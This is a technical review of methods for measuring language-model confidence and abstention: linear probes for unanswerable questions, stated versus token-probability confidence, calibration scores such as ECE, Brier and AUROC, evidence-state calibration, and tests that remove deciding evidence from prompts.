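Inside a model, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. With access to these, a researcher can look for a pattern that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions before the model writes anything. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* does this in four steps, using questions about supplied passages:

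1. Record the activations at the end of the prompt for examples of both kinds.
2. Subtract the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. The result is a direction, v, and there is one for every layer and token position considered.
3. Add each candidate direction to the model's activations on separate questions, and keep the one that most increases the probability that the model begins its reply with the word "unanswerable".
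4. Score a new question by how far its activations h point along that direction, h · v / |v|, and call it unanswerable if the score exceeds a threshold.

On the dataset the direction came from, this method caught 83.6% of unanswerable questions with Llama-3-8B and 81.9% with Gemma-3-12B. An ordinary trained classifier did slightly better, at 87.0% and 86.4%. But on other datasets, the classifier's catch rate dropped by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction. Adding the direction strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases, so it affects behaviour and isn't merely correlated with the labels.

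*Knowing When Not to Answer* tested how well such classifiers generalise in six newer open models. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. As with pairwise accuracy, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on one set of maths problems with missing information scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another, and those trained on one set of questions about passages scored 0.77 to 0.90 on another. But classifiers trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets.

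The classifiers trained on single questions also failed in conversations where the user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. In 74 to 98% of these conversations, they indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information. Training on conversations raised the AUROC to about 0.93, but a program that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91.

Even where these classifiers work, a simple instruction may do better. On single questions, four models behaved correctly 32 to 43% of the time unaided, 52 to 61% when a classifier decided whether they should abstain, and 58 to 66% when an extra line in the prompt told them to abstain if unsure. The main difficulty with the classifiers was that their thresholds did not carry over between datasets. In the two models examined for this, a threshold set on other datasets flagged 94 to 99% of the maths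 problems as unanswerable and none of the SQuAD questions. An evaluator who wants to use an internal classifier therefore needs labelled examples from the same kind of material as the test questions.

A working classifier can still show whether a model that fails to abstain has registered that information is missing, which behaviour can't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) looked for this signal in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It used maths problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key quantity. *Knowing When Not to Answer* repeated the test on one of these models and separated solvable from unsolvable problems with an AUROC of 0.87 on one set and 0.95 on another.

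### Stated confidence and standing by an answer

People usually take a stated confidence of 90% to mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. Kumaran tested whether it does. In the first phase of his experiment, a model answers a question and then, in a separate call, rates how likely its answer is to be correct. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again, and chooses between giving the answer to a fictitious user and abstaining. Each confidence rating can then be used to predict both whether the answer was right and whether the model later chose to give it.

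Four models answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They took up to 2,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four options, and 500 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which have ten. Kumaran calculated the AUROC for each prediction and subtracted:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
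|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The ranges cover all eight combinations of model and dataset, but the gaps for numerical ratings exclude the combination in which Gemma 4 nearly always gave 100. The pattern is clearest for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA. Its labelled confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers (0.533) but good at predicting which answers it would stand by (0.796). Its token probabilities were about equally good at predicting which answers were right (0.663) and which it would stand by (0.635). The pattern also held with the neutral prompt, which didn't call for caution.

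A gap like this doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives four answers confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, that the first and third are right, and that it abstains below 0.65. Confidence predicts whether the model abstains with an AUROC of 1, because the threshold alone determines the decision. It ranks a right answer above a wrong one in three of four pairs, so its AUROC for correctness is 0.75. The gap is 0.25, even though confidence in this example is only a noisy estimate of correctness.

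To deal with this objection, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever the token probabilities could account for. He fitted

stated confidence = α + β × calibrated token probability + residual

for each model and dataset, and tested what the residual predicts. If stated confidence were just a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, he argues, the residual would be noise and predict neither outcome. For the labelled ratings, it still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is chance. When he did the reverse and removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, what remained predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

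This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the noise arises only when the model produces its rating. But the model could still form a faulty internal estimate of correctness and use it for both the rating and the decision to answer or abstain. Errors in that estimate would predict abstention but not correctness, just as a separate readiness to commit would. The analysis also assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. Whether the cause is a faulty estimate or a separate readiness to commit, part of the variation in stated confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right. An evaluator therefore can't show that stated confidence predicts errors by showing that it predicts abstention.

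The result extends to reasoning models. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode on four datasets, including the very hard free-text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 model-dataset combinations, with a median of 0.16. None of these datasets supplies documents or varies the evidence, so the experiments concern confidence in answers from memory and reasoning. They do not test how stated confidence changes when a deciding document is removed.

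### What the activations show

Kumaran then examined Gemma 4's activations at the token immediately after its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) had found that models gather information about confidence from the answer, store it at that token and retrieve it when asked for a rating. He trained one classifier on these activations to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later abstain. The first reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the second 0.94, even though the activations came before any mention of abstaining. All three confidence signals together predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of only about 0.82. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the classifiers reached only 0.53 and 0.68, so most of this information appears after that point.

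The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns (the cosine between their directions was −0.01). Along the decision direction, the questions formed two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the questions, and Gemma 4 later abstained on 15.3%. The decision was apparently almost settled before the model had the option to abstain. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.64 for correctness and 0.95 for the decision.

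To test for cause and effect, Kumaran computed a direction in Gemma 4's activations that separates high from low stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token probability. Pushing the activations along the remaining direction towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. Pushing along the part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so both kinds of information seem to influence the decision.

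### Whether confidence causes abstention

An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models use confidence when they decide to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options, then was given them again with a fifth option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6%, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its calibrated token probability from the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, which is in effect its own threshold.

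Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B to test whether its confidence affects its decision to abstain or only predicts it. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which its best option was much more probable than abstaining and over 25 on which the two were close, and used the difference as a confidence direction. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it most strongly towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real answers and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

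The effect is impressively large, but the experiment doesn't completely isolate confidence. The two groups of questions differed in the probability of abstaining as well as in the probability of the best answer, so the direction may directly push the model towards or away from the abstain option. The 67% has the same problem, because the measured shift in confidence includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome the shift is supposed to explain.

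In the last phase the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold literally. The instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At a calibrated confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of 46%, so GPT-4o abstained on half the questions where it was 80% confident, even when told to answer at anything above 46%. Gemma 3 27B largely ignored the original instruction, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 80% sure" into a prompt can't assume that the model will do so.

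Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models in this study, even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse at identifying correct answers. Later experiments on commitment followed up on this finding.

### Choosing a signal

An evaluator can read confidence before or after the model answers. Reading it before is useful for deciding whether to run another search or order a test, because the model doesn't have to give an answer first. P(True), P(Sufficient) and stated confidence all need a particular answer to rate. These ratings should come from a separate call that doesn't mention abstaining. When Kumaran and colleagues read GPT-4o's option probabilities under an instruction to abstain below a threshold, the probabilities already reflected that instruction.

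Which methods an evaluator can use depends on their access to the model. Internal classifiers require its weights. Whether token probabilities are available depends on the service that runs the model. Kumaran could get them for the closed Gemini 3 Flash but not for Kimi K2 Think or GPT-oss-120B, whose weights are public. An evaluator who can see only the model's text can combine its stated confidence with the agreement among sampled answers. They can also ask the model to say whether the evidence settles the answer, though Zhang and colleagues tested only the version that reads a probability. Training can improve stated confidence, and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that it does so by sharpening a signal the model already has.

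For models that answer without reasoning, calibrated token probability was the best guide to correctness in all of Kumaran's comparisons. It is much less useful after a long chain of reasoning, because the model has usually settled on an answer by then and gives it a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. When Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for the current answer, the model's stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons, for instance by 0.70 to 0.54 for Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro. Measuring agreement among complete runs avoids relying on the final token's probability, but every extra sample requires generating another full chain of reasoning.

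## Scoring confidence against correctness and against changes in evidence

An evaluator who has a confidence number for every matched case can compare those numbers with whether the answers are right and with how much the success rate changes when the evidence changes. A confidence measure can pass one check and fail the other. In the invented example below, a model answers two questions ten times each, with and without the document that settles them, and the evaluator measures its confidence in two ways.

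| Question | Deciding document | Right answers out of ten | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Missing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Hard | Shown | 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Easy | Missing | 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy | Shown | 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Signal A differs between the hard question and the easy one but does not change with the document. Signal B changes by the right amount when the evidence changes but is always 0.1 too low.

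### Three standard scores

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

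Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)².

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. It works like the pairwise accuracy used to audit the test cases. ECE and the Brier score are best at 0, and AUROC is best at 1.

| Score over the 40 answers | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.130 |
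| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) gives the better score to signal A, which does not respond to the evidence, because signal A is perfectly calibrated. Half the answers with a confidence of 0.5 are right, as are 80% of those with a confidence of 0.8.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all of signal B's confidences would leave its AUROC at 0.86 but raise its ECE to 0.375. An evaluator who wants to answer only the most promising 30% of questions needs just the order, but one who sets a confidence threshold of 80% also needs the confidences to match the actual accuracy.

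The Brier score is sensitive to both, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. A signal that always gives the overall success rate r scores r(1 − r), which is 0.25 if half the answers are right and 0.09 if 90% are. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable. Random variation in sampling also adds to the score, and accounts for 0.12 of both scores in the table. Li and colleagues reduce this part by comparing confidence with the success rate over ten answers instead of with single outcomes. A perfect signal would then score between 0.003 and 0.008 on their three datasets.

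### How binning changes the calibration error

ECE can change a great deal with the number of bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.62 and gets 78% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.78 and gets 62% right. It is more confident in the group it gets right less often. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.16. With five bins, both fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, where confidence and accuracy both average 0.70, so the ECE is 0.

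Many narrow bins create the opposite problem, because a bin with few answers shows a gap by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.5, the expected gap between its confidence and the share that are correct is 0.12. With 100 answers, the expected gap is still 0.04. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that binned ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists its tendency to fall as the test set grows as one of its faults. A model tested on 200 questions can therefore look worse calibrated than an identical one tested on 5,000. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of ECE is guaranteed to approach the true value without some assumption about the data.

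Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to interpret when models state their confidence as a number, because they use so few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Most of the bins used to calculate ECE are then empty or nearly so, and the score is little more than the gap between confidence and accuracy at two or three ratings. Dai and Wang recommend looking at the distribution of ratings before interpreting any calibration score, a quick check that would catch most cases where a few ratings dominate.

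### Pooling easy and hard questions

AUROC doesn't use bins, but it can be high just because a test mixes easy and hard questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times and the second right once. All ten answers to the first question have a confidence score of 1, and all ten answers to the second have a score of 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, because right and wrong answers to the same question have the same score.

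Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC,

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same question, so λ is 0.18. If a test has only one answer per question, as many do, λ is 0 and the AUROC measures nothing except how well the signal ranks questions.

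Bulut found that differences in problem difficulty can greatly inflate pooled scores in real data. Earlier work had reported that a model's internal activity very early in its reasoning predicts whether it will succeed. Bulut's reconstruction of one such result had an AUROC of 0.849 after only four tokens when answers to all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when answers were compared within each problem. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues found a milder effect in five reasoning models. All four of their measures of token certainty were better at identifying which questions a model would get right than which of its answers to a given question were right.

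Pooling can also mislead when an evaluator compares methods. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled results for four groups of questions but warns against relying on them, because pooling can change which of two methods looks better. For agents that work in steps, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares only ratings from the same step of the same task. Otherwise a step in a successful attempt might get a higher rating just because the attempt is nearly over.

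With matched cases, the useful comparison is between answers to the same question from different evidence states. On the hard question in the invented example, signal A has an AUROC of 0.5 and signal B has 0.9. Comparing answers from a single evidence state cannot test a confidence score read before answering, because all ten sampled answers have the same score.

### Why good calibration is not enough

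Li and colleagues define *evidence-state calibration* by two conditions:

1. Among all evidence states with confidence c, the average success rate is c.
2. Between any two evidence states of the same question, confidence changes by as much as the success rate does.

The first is ordinary calibration. Signal A meets it and fails the second condition, while signal B does the reverse.

On the hard question, the success rate is 0.1 without the document and 0.9 with it, and signal A is 0.5 both times. Its confidence matches the average success rate, but it is 0.4 too high in one state and 0.4 too low in the other, so its mean squared error is 0.16. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of error always splits into two parts. For a question with m evidence states, let p_s be the success rate in state s, c_s the confidence, and e_s = c_s − p_s the error. Write each error as the average error ē plus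 a deviation from it. After squaring and averaging, the cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero:

average of e_s² = ē² + average of (e_s − ē)².

The last term is the variance of the errors. A variance also equals half the average squared difference between two values, taken over all ordered pairs. For states s and t, the difference between the errors is

δ_st = (c_t − c_s) − (p_t − p_s),

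which is the change in confidence minus the change in success. Therefore

average of (c_s − p_s)² = (c̄ − p̄)² + (1 / 2m²) Σ δ_st²,

where c̄ and p̄ are the question's average confidence and success rate. The first term is the error between problems, which is zero if the model knows how hard each question is on average. The second is the error within a problem, which is zero only if confidence follows the evidence. For a whole test, Li and colleagues average both terms over the questions, weighting each question by its number of states.

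For signal A on the hard question, the first term is (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0. Of the four ordered pairs of states, counting each state paired with itself, one has a δ of 0.8, one has −0.8, and the other two have 0, so the second term is (0.64 + 0.64) / 8 = 0.16. Choosing a different constant doesn't help. A confidence of 0.7 in both states has a squared error of 0.20, which is 0.04 between problems plus the same 0.16 within them.

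A correction that only rescales confidence can't remove the 0.16 either, because two answers with equal confidence will still have equal confidence afterward. *Beyond calibration* (2022) constructs a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible, although its confidence differs from the true probability in every case. This is possible because calibration only requires confidence to match the average true probability across cases that share a score.

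### Scores that follow the evidence

Two scores from Li and colleagues test the second condition directly. The *change correlation* takes every pair of evidence states of the same question, ordered from less to more evidence, and correlates the change in confidence with the change in success:

ρ_Δ = Corr(c_t − c_s, p_t − p_s).

A correlation ignores the average change, so a signal that rises by the same amount whenever the prompt gets more evidence earns no credit. It also ignores scale, so it would be a perfect 1 if confidence always moved by a tenth of what it should. The other score, ΔMAE, detects this error in scale because it averages the size of the mismatch, |δ_st|, over the same pairs. In the invented example, ΔMAE is 0.5 for signal A and 0 for signal B. Signal A's change correlation is undefined because its confidence never changes.

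The standard scores and the change scores can give conflicting results for real models too. One of the three datasets, MIMIC, consists of real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. The table gives results for Kimi K2.6 without further training. The rescaled row uses Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve mapping the model's confidence to its success rates on separate cases.

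| Kimi K2.6 on MIMIC | Brier score | AUROC | Change correlation | ΔMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering now | 0.219 | 0.686 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.124 | 0.686 | 0.296 | 0.190 |
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.686 | 0.247 | 0.182 |

Rescaling nearly halves the Brier score, but the AUROC stays the same and the change correlation gets slightly worse. Stated confidence has the lowest ΔMAE and also the lowest change correlation. On this dataset, the success rate changes by at most 0.1 in about three quarters of the pairs, so a signal can get a low ΔMAE by hardly changing. Evaluators should therefore report both ΔMAE and the change correlation.

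A model could still get a good change correlation by treating every biopsy as decisive, regardless of what it shows. To check for this, Li and colleagues also correlate confidence with success among questions with the same kind of evidence, such as cases with only a history. The untrained probability of answering did poorly on this measure, with correlations of 0.22 for Kimi K2.6 on MIMIC and 0.14 for Qwen3.5-9B.

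The failure is easiest to see on questions that need a chain of three facts. One such question asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. One paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, another names Ali as the first convert, and the last names the arbitrator, Abu Musa Ashaari. When the model had the first two paragraphs of such a chain but not the last, its confidence averaged 0.71 and its success rate was 0.06. Li and colleagues also showed the model two of the three needed paragraphs and varied which two. The success rate was high only when the final paragraph was included, but confidence was similar in all three versions. The model's confidence seems to have depended on the amount of relevant material and not on whether that material contained the answer.

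Another question asks when the people who first brought enslaved Africans to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Facts shown | Success rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| The films were shot in New Zealand | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Also: the Dutch brought enslaved Africans to New York | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Also: a Dutch navigator sighted New Zealand in December 1642 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

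Confidence rose by 0.86 before the model had any chance of answering correctly, then fell slightly when the date appeared in the text. On the similar question about Alaska's preferred party and the Senate, the final paragraph raised the success rate from 0 to 0.2, while confidence dropped from 0.50 to 0.11.

### Scores for evidence that arrives in turns

When evidence arrives over a conversation, an evaluator can score confidence turn by turn. Zhang and colleagues use two scores for this. *Calibration by information level* (InfoECE) groups answers by how much of the conversation has passed, so turn 3 of 6 belongs with turn 5 of 10:

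InfoECE = (1/B) Σ |acc_b − conf_b|,

where B is the number of levels. This is the measure behind the gaps of 80 and 5 percentage points for P(True) and P(Sufficient) in the city-guessing game. Errors can cancel within a level. If a model says 0.5 about every city at the halfway point, always gets half of them right and never the other half, its gap at that level is zero.

*Kendall's tau* measures how consistently confidence rises over the turns of one conversation:

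τ = (C − D) / (L(L − 1)/2),

where L is the number of turns, C the number of pairs of turns in which the later one has higher confidence, and D the number in which it has lower confidence. It is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and −1 if it always falls. Zhang and colleagues average it over conversations.

τ doesn't measure whether the answers are getting better. If the four rows about New Zealand were turns, confidence would be higher on the later turn in five of the six pairs, for a τ of 0.67, but the InfoECE would be 0.48. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result when Qwen2.5-72B reasoned before stating its confidence in the city game. Its τ was 0.79, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points.

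### What an ideal reasoner's confidence does

Zhang and colleagues say that a model's confidence should typically rise as a conversation adds useful information. Whether that expectation is fair depends on what the confidence is about.

Take a reasoner who updates perfectly on evidence, and consider its belief in one fixed answer. Before a test result arrives, its expected later belief equals its present belief:

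E[later belief in answer a] = present belief in answer a.

This is the *martingale property*. If the reasoner expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have grounds for being more confident today.

Of 100 women with a file like the tired woman's, which lacked a ferritin result, 85 have iron deficiency. Suppose the other 15 all have an inherited blood disorder, and that ferritin is low in 80 of the women with iron deficiency and in one of the women with the disorder.

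| Ferritin result | Women | Belief in iron deficiency | Best answer | Confidence in best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 81 | 80/81 = 0.99 | Iron deficiency | 0.99 |
| Not low | 19 | 5/19 = 0.26 | Blood disorder | 14/19 = 0.74 |
| Average over the 100 | | 0.85 | | 0.94 |

The average belief in iron deficiency is still 0.85, but the average confidence in the best answer rises from 0.85 to 0.94, because the reasoner can change its answer when the result favors the other one. This average can never fall, because the reasoner can use the result to choose the best answer for each group instead of one answer for all 100 women, and could always keep the old answer. Schwarz and Skyrms both present the statistician I. J. Good's general proof that free evidence can't lower the expected value of a decision. Choosing an answer is the special case in which a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong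 one 0.

The ideal reasoner's confidence in its best answer sometimes falls after new evidence. For 19 of the 100 women, it falls from 0.85 to 0.74. A fall can even be the usual outcome. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have disease X, 30 have Y and 20 have Z, and a test is positive in ten of the patients with X and in nobody else. For the 90 patients who test negative, X is still the best answer, but confidence in it falls from 0.50 to 40/90, or 0.44. Tau counts the direction of each change but not its size, so it would lower the ideal reasoner's score in nine cases out of ten.

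A clue that only eliminates possibilities can lower the confidence a model should have in its best guess. If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and four Asian cities 0.1 each, learning that the city is in Asia rules out Paris and should raise each of the others to 0.25. The model's confidence in its best guess should therefore fall from 0.6 to 0.25.

Requiring confidence to rise at every turn is more reasonable in the guessing-game conversations that Zhang and colleagues built, because they had the clues written to be helpful and kept only conversations that ended with a correct guess and no other candidate left. A steady fall in confidence across many of these conversations would be suspicious, but a single drop is not an error. A model trained to make its confidence rise at every turn would learn to ignore clues against its leading answer.

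Rising confidence is easier to defend for the correct answer. In the ferritin example, average belief in iron deficiency rises from 0.85 to 0.95 among the women who have it, and average belief in the blood disorder rises from 0.15 to 0.69 among those who have that. This fits a result from Zhang and colleagues. When they scored confidence in the correct answer instead of the model's current guess, τ for agreement among samples rose from 0.03 to 0.63 for Llama 3.1 70B in the city game. Only an evaluator who knows the correct answer can score confidence this way.

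The ferritin example also shows that even an excellent confidence signal will not score perfectly on individual questions. Given the file alone, a model that always answers "iron deficiency" has a success rate of 1 for 85 of the women and 0 for the other 15. The best possible confidence is 0.85, yet its mean squared error against those rates is 0.13. When a woman with the blood disorder gets a result that isn't low, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 while ideal confidence falls. Averaged over all 100 women, though, both rise from 0.85 to 0.94. The condition that confidence should change by as much as success therefore makes sense as an average over similar cases.

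### Testing for predictable changes in belief

An evaluator can test the martingale property without knowing any correct answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a line that predicts the change in a model's belief from its earlier belief:

later belief − earlier belief = β₀ + M × earlier belief + error.

The slope M is zero for an ideal reasoner. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to move up relative to low ones, so the model's reasoning reinforces its starting opinion. He et al. tested six older models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. For GPT-4o on contested opinions, without special instructions, the slope was 0.067, so a belief that started at 0.9 gained about 0.05 more per reasoning step than one that started at 0.1.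 Forecasts tended to be worse where the slope was steeper.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, estimated each belief from the tested model's text. Random errors in its estimates of the earlier belief are unlikely to explain the positive slopes, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope down. But the experiments used the model's own reasoning as the evidence, so they don't show how a model responds to a new document.

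Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test of how far beliefs move. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For an ideal reasoner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Before two coin tosses, the belief that both will be heads is 0.25, so uncertainty is 3/16, and it falls to 0 once both results are known. If the first toss is heads and the second tails, the belief goes from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0, so movement is 5/16. The four possible sequences have movements of 5/16, 5/16, 1/16 and 1/16, which average 3/16. A model whose confidence swings back and forth without ending up more certain would show too much movement on average over many questions.

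Both tests require evidence that could have either supported or counted against the correct answer. If an evaluator adds only documents that support the correct answer, belief in that answer should rise on average, so a predictable rise does not indicate faulty reasoning.

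## Taking the deciding evidence away

A removal test shows whether a model's answer depends on a particular piece of evidence, and whether the model detects that the piece is missing. The evaluator starts with a case that the model reliably answers correctly with the full evidence, so that a later failure is unlikely to come from a lack of skill. They then remove the deciding item and ask the same question in the same words, without mentioning that anything is missing. The instructions should allow the model to abstain both times. Asking the question with no evidence at all also helps, because it shows how often the model can answer correctly from memory or by guessing.

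Without the biopsy report in the newborn's file, a model might respond in any of these ways (the replies are invented):

| Outcome | Example | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | "The X-ray suggests a blockage low in the bowel, but I'd need a biopsy to name the cause." | The model noticed the gap, or it abstains on everything. |
| Answers correctly | "Hirschsprung disease." | The rest of the file was enough for this model, memory filled the gap, or the model guessed. |
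| Answers wrongly | "Intestinal atresia." | The model committed without adequate evidence. |
| Describes missing evidence | "The biopsy shows no nerve cells, so this is Hirschsprung disease." | The model invented the evidence, even though the diagnosis is right. |

Evaluators should record invented evidence separately from correctness, because accuracy would count the last reply as a success.

### Partial evidence can be worse than none

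Joren and colleagues compared how models answer with sufficient and insufficient context. This table covers their 115 hand-labelled cases, 63 of them with sufficient context. All the models date from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: right / abstained / wrong (%) | Insufficient: right / abstained / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
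| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 3.2% of the time when the context was sufficient and more than ten times as often when it was insufficient. A test with only sufficient contexts would have made it look the safest of the five models.

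Insufficient context can also lead to more wrong answers than no context. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only the questions whose context was insufficient, which may be harder, but this can't explain the whole increase. Insufficient contexts made up about 23% of cases in the dataset where they were least common. Even if all of Gemma's no-context errors had fallen within that 23%, its error rate there would have been only 45%.

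Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident and so less willing to abstain. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that confidence rises with the amount of relevant material, whether or not it contains the answer. Partial evidence also supplies names and dates that look like possible answers.

Training may also teach a model to answer when its passages are insufficient. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions with their passages and correct answers, although their rater classified more than half of such contexts as insufficient. The model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to zero, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%.

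Measuring only accuracy can miss an increase in wrong answers. On MuSiQue, adding passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from 2.8% to 19.6%, but also raised its wrong answers from 20.8% to 26.8%. On HotpotQA, however, its wrong answers fell slightly.

A model that still answers correctly after the deciding evidence is removed may have inferred the answer from the remaining context rather than known it beforehand. Joren and colleagues still found many right answers with insufficient context after they excluded questions that the model could answer with no context. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The run with no evidence helps identify such cases, because the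 model fails without the context and succeeds with part of it.

### Questions that the evidence partly covers

Joren and colleagues label a context insufficient even if it answers most of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) scores each part of a question separately. In one of its cases, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. If the reference material covers only the first two, a good reply answers those and makes no claim about the third.

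Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 such cases, five times each. When the prompt simply gave the models the reference material, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. A claim counted as unsupported even if it was true, so these are not error rates. After Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Llama also withheld answers to 7% of the parts the material did cover.

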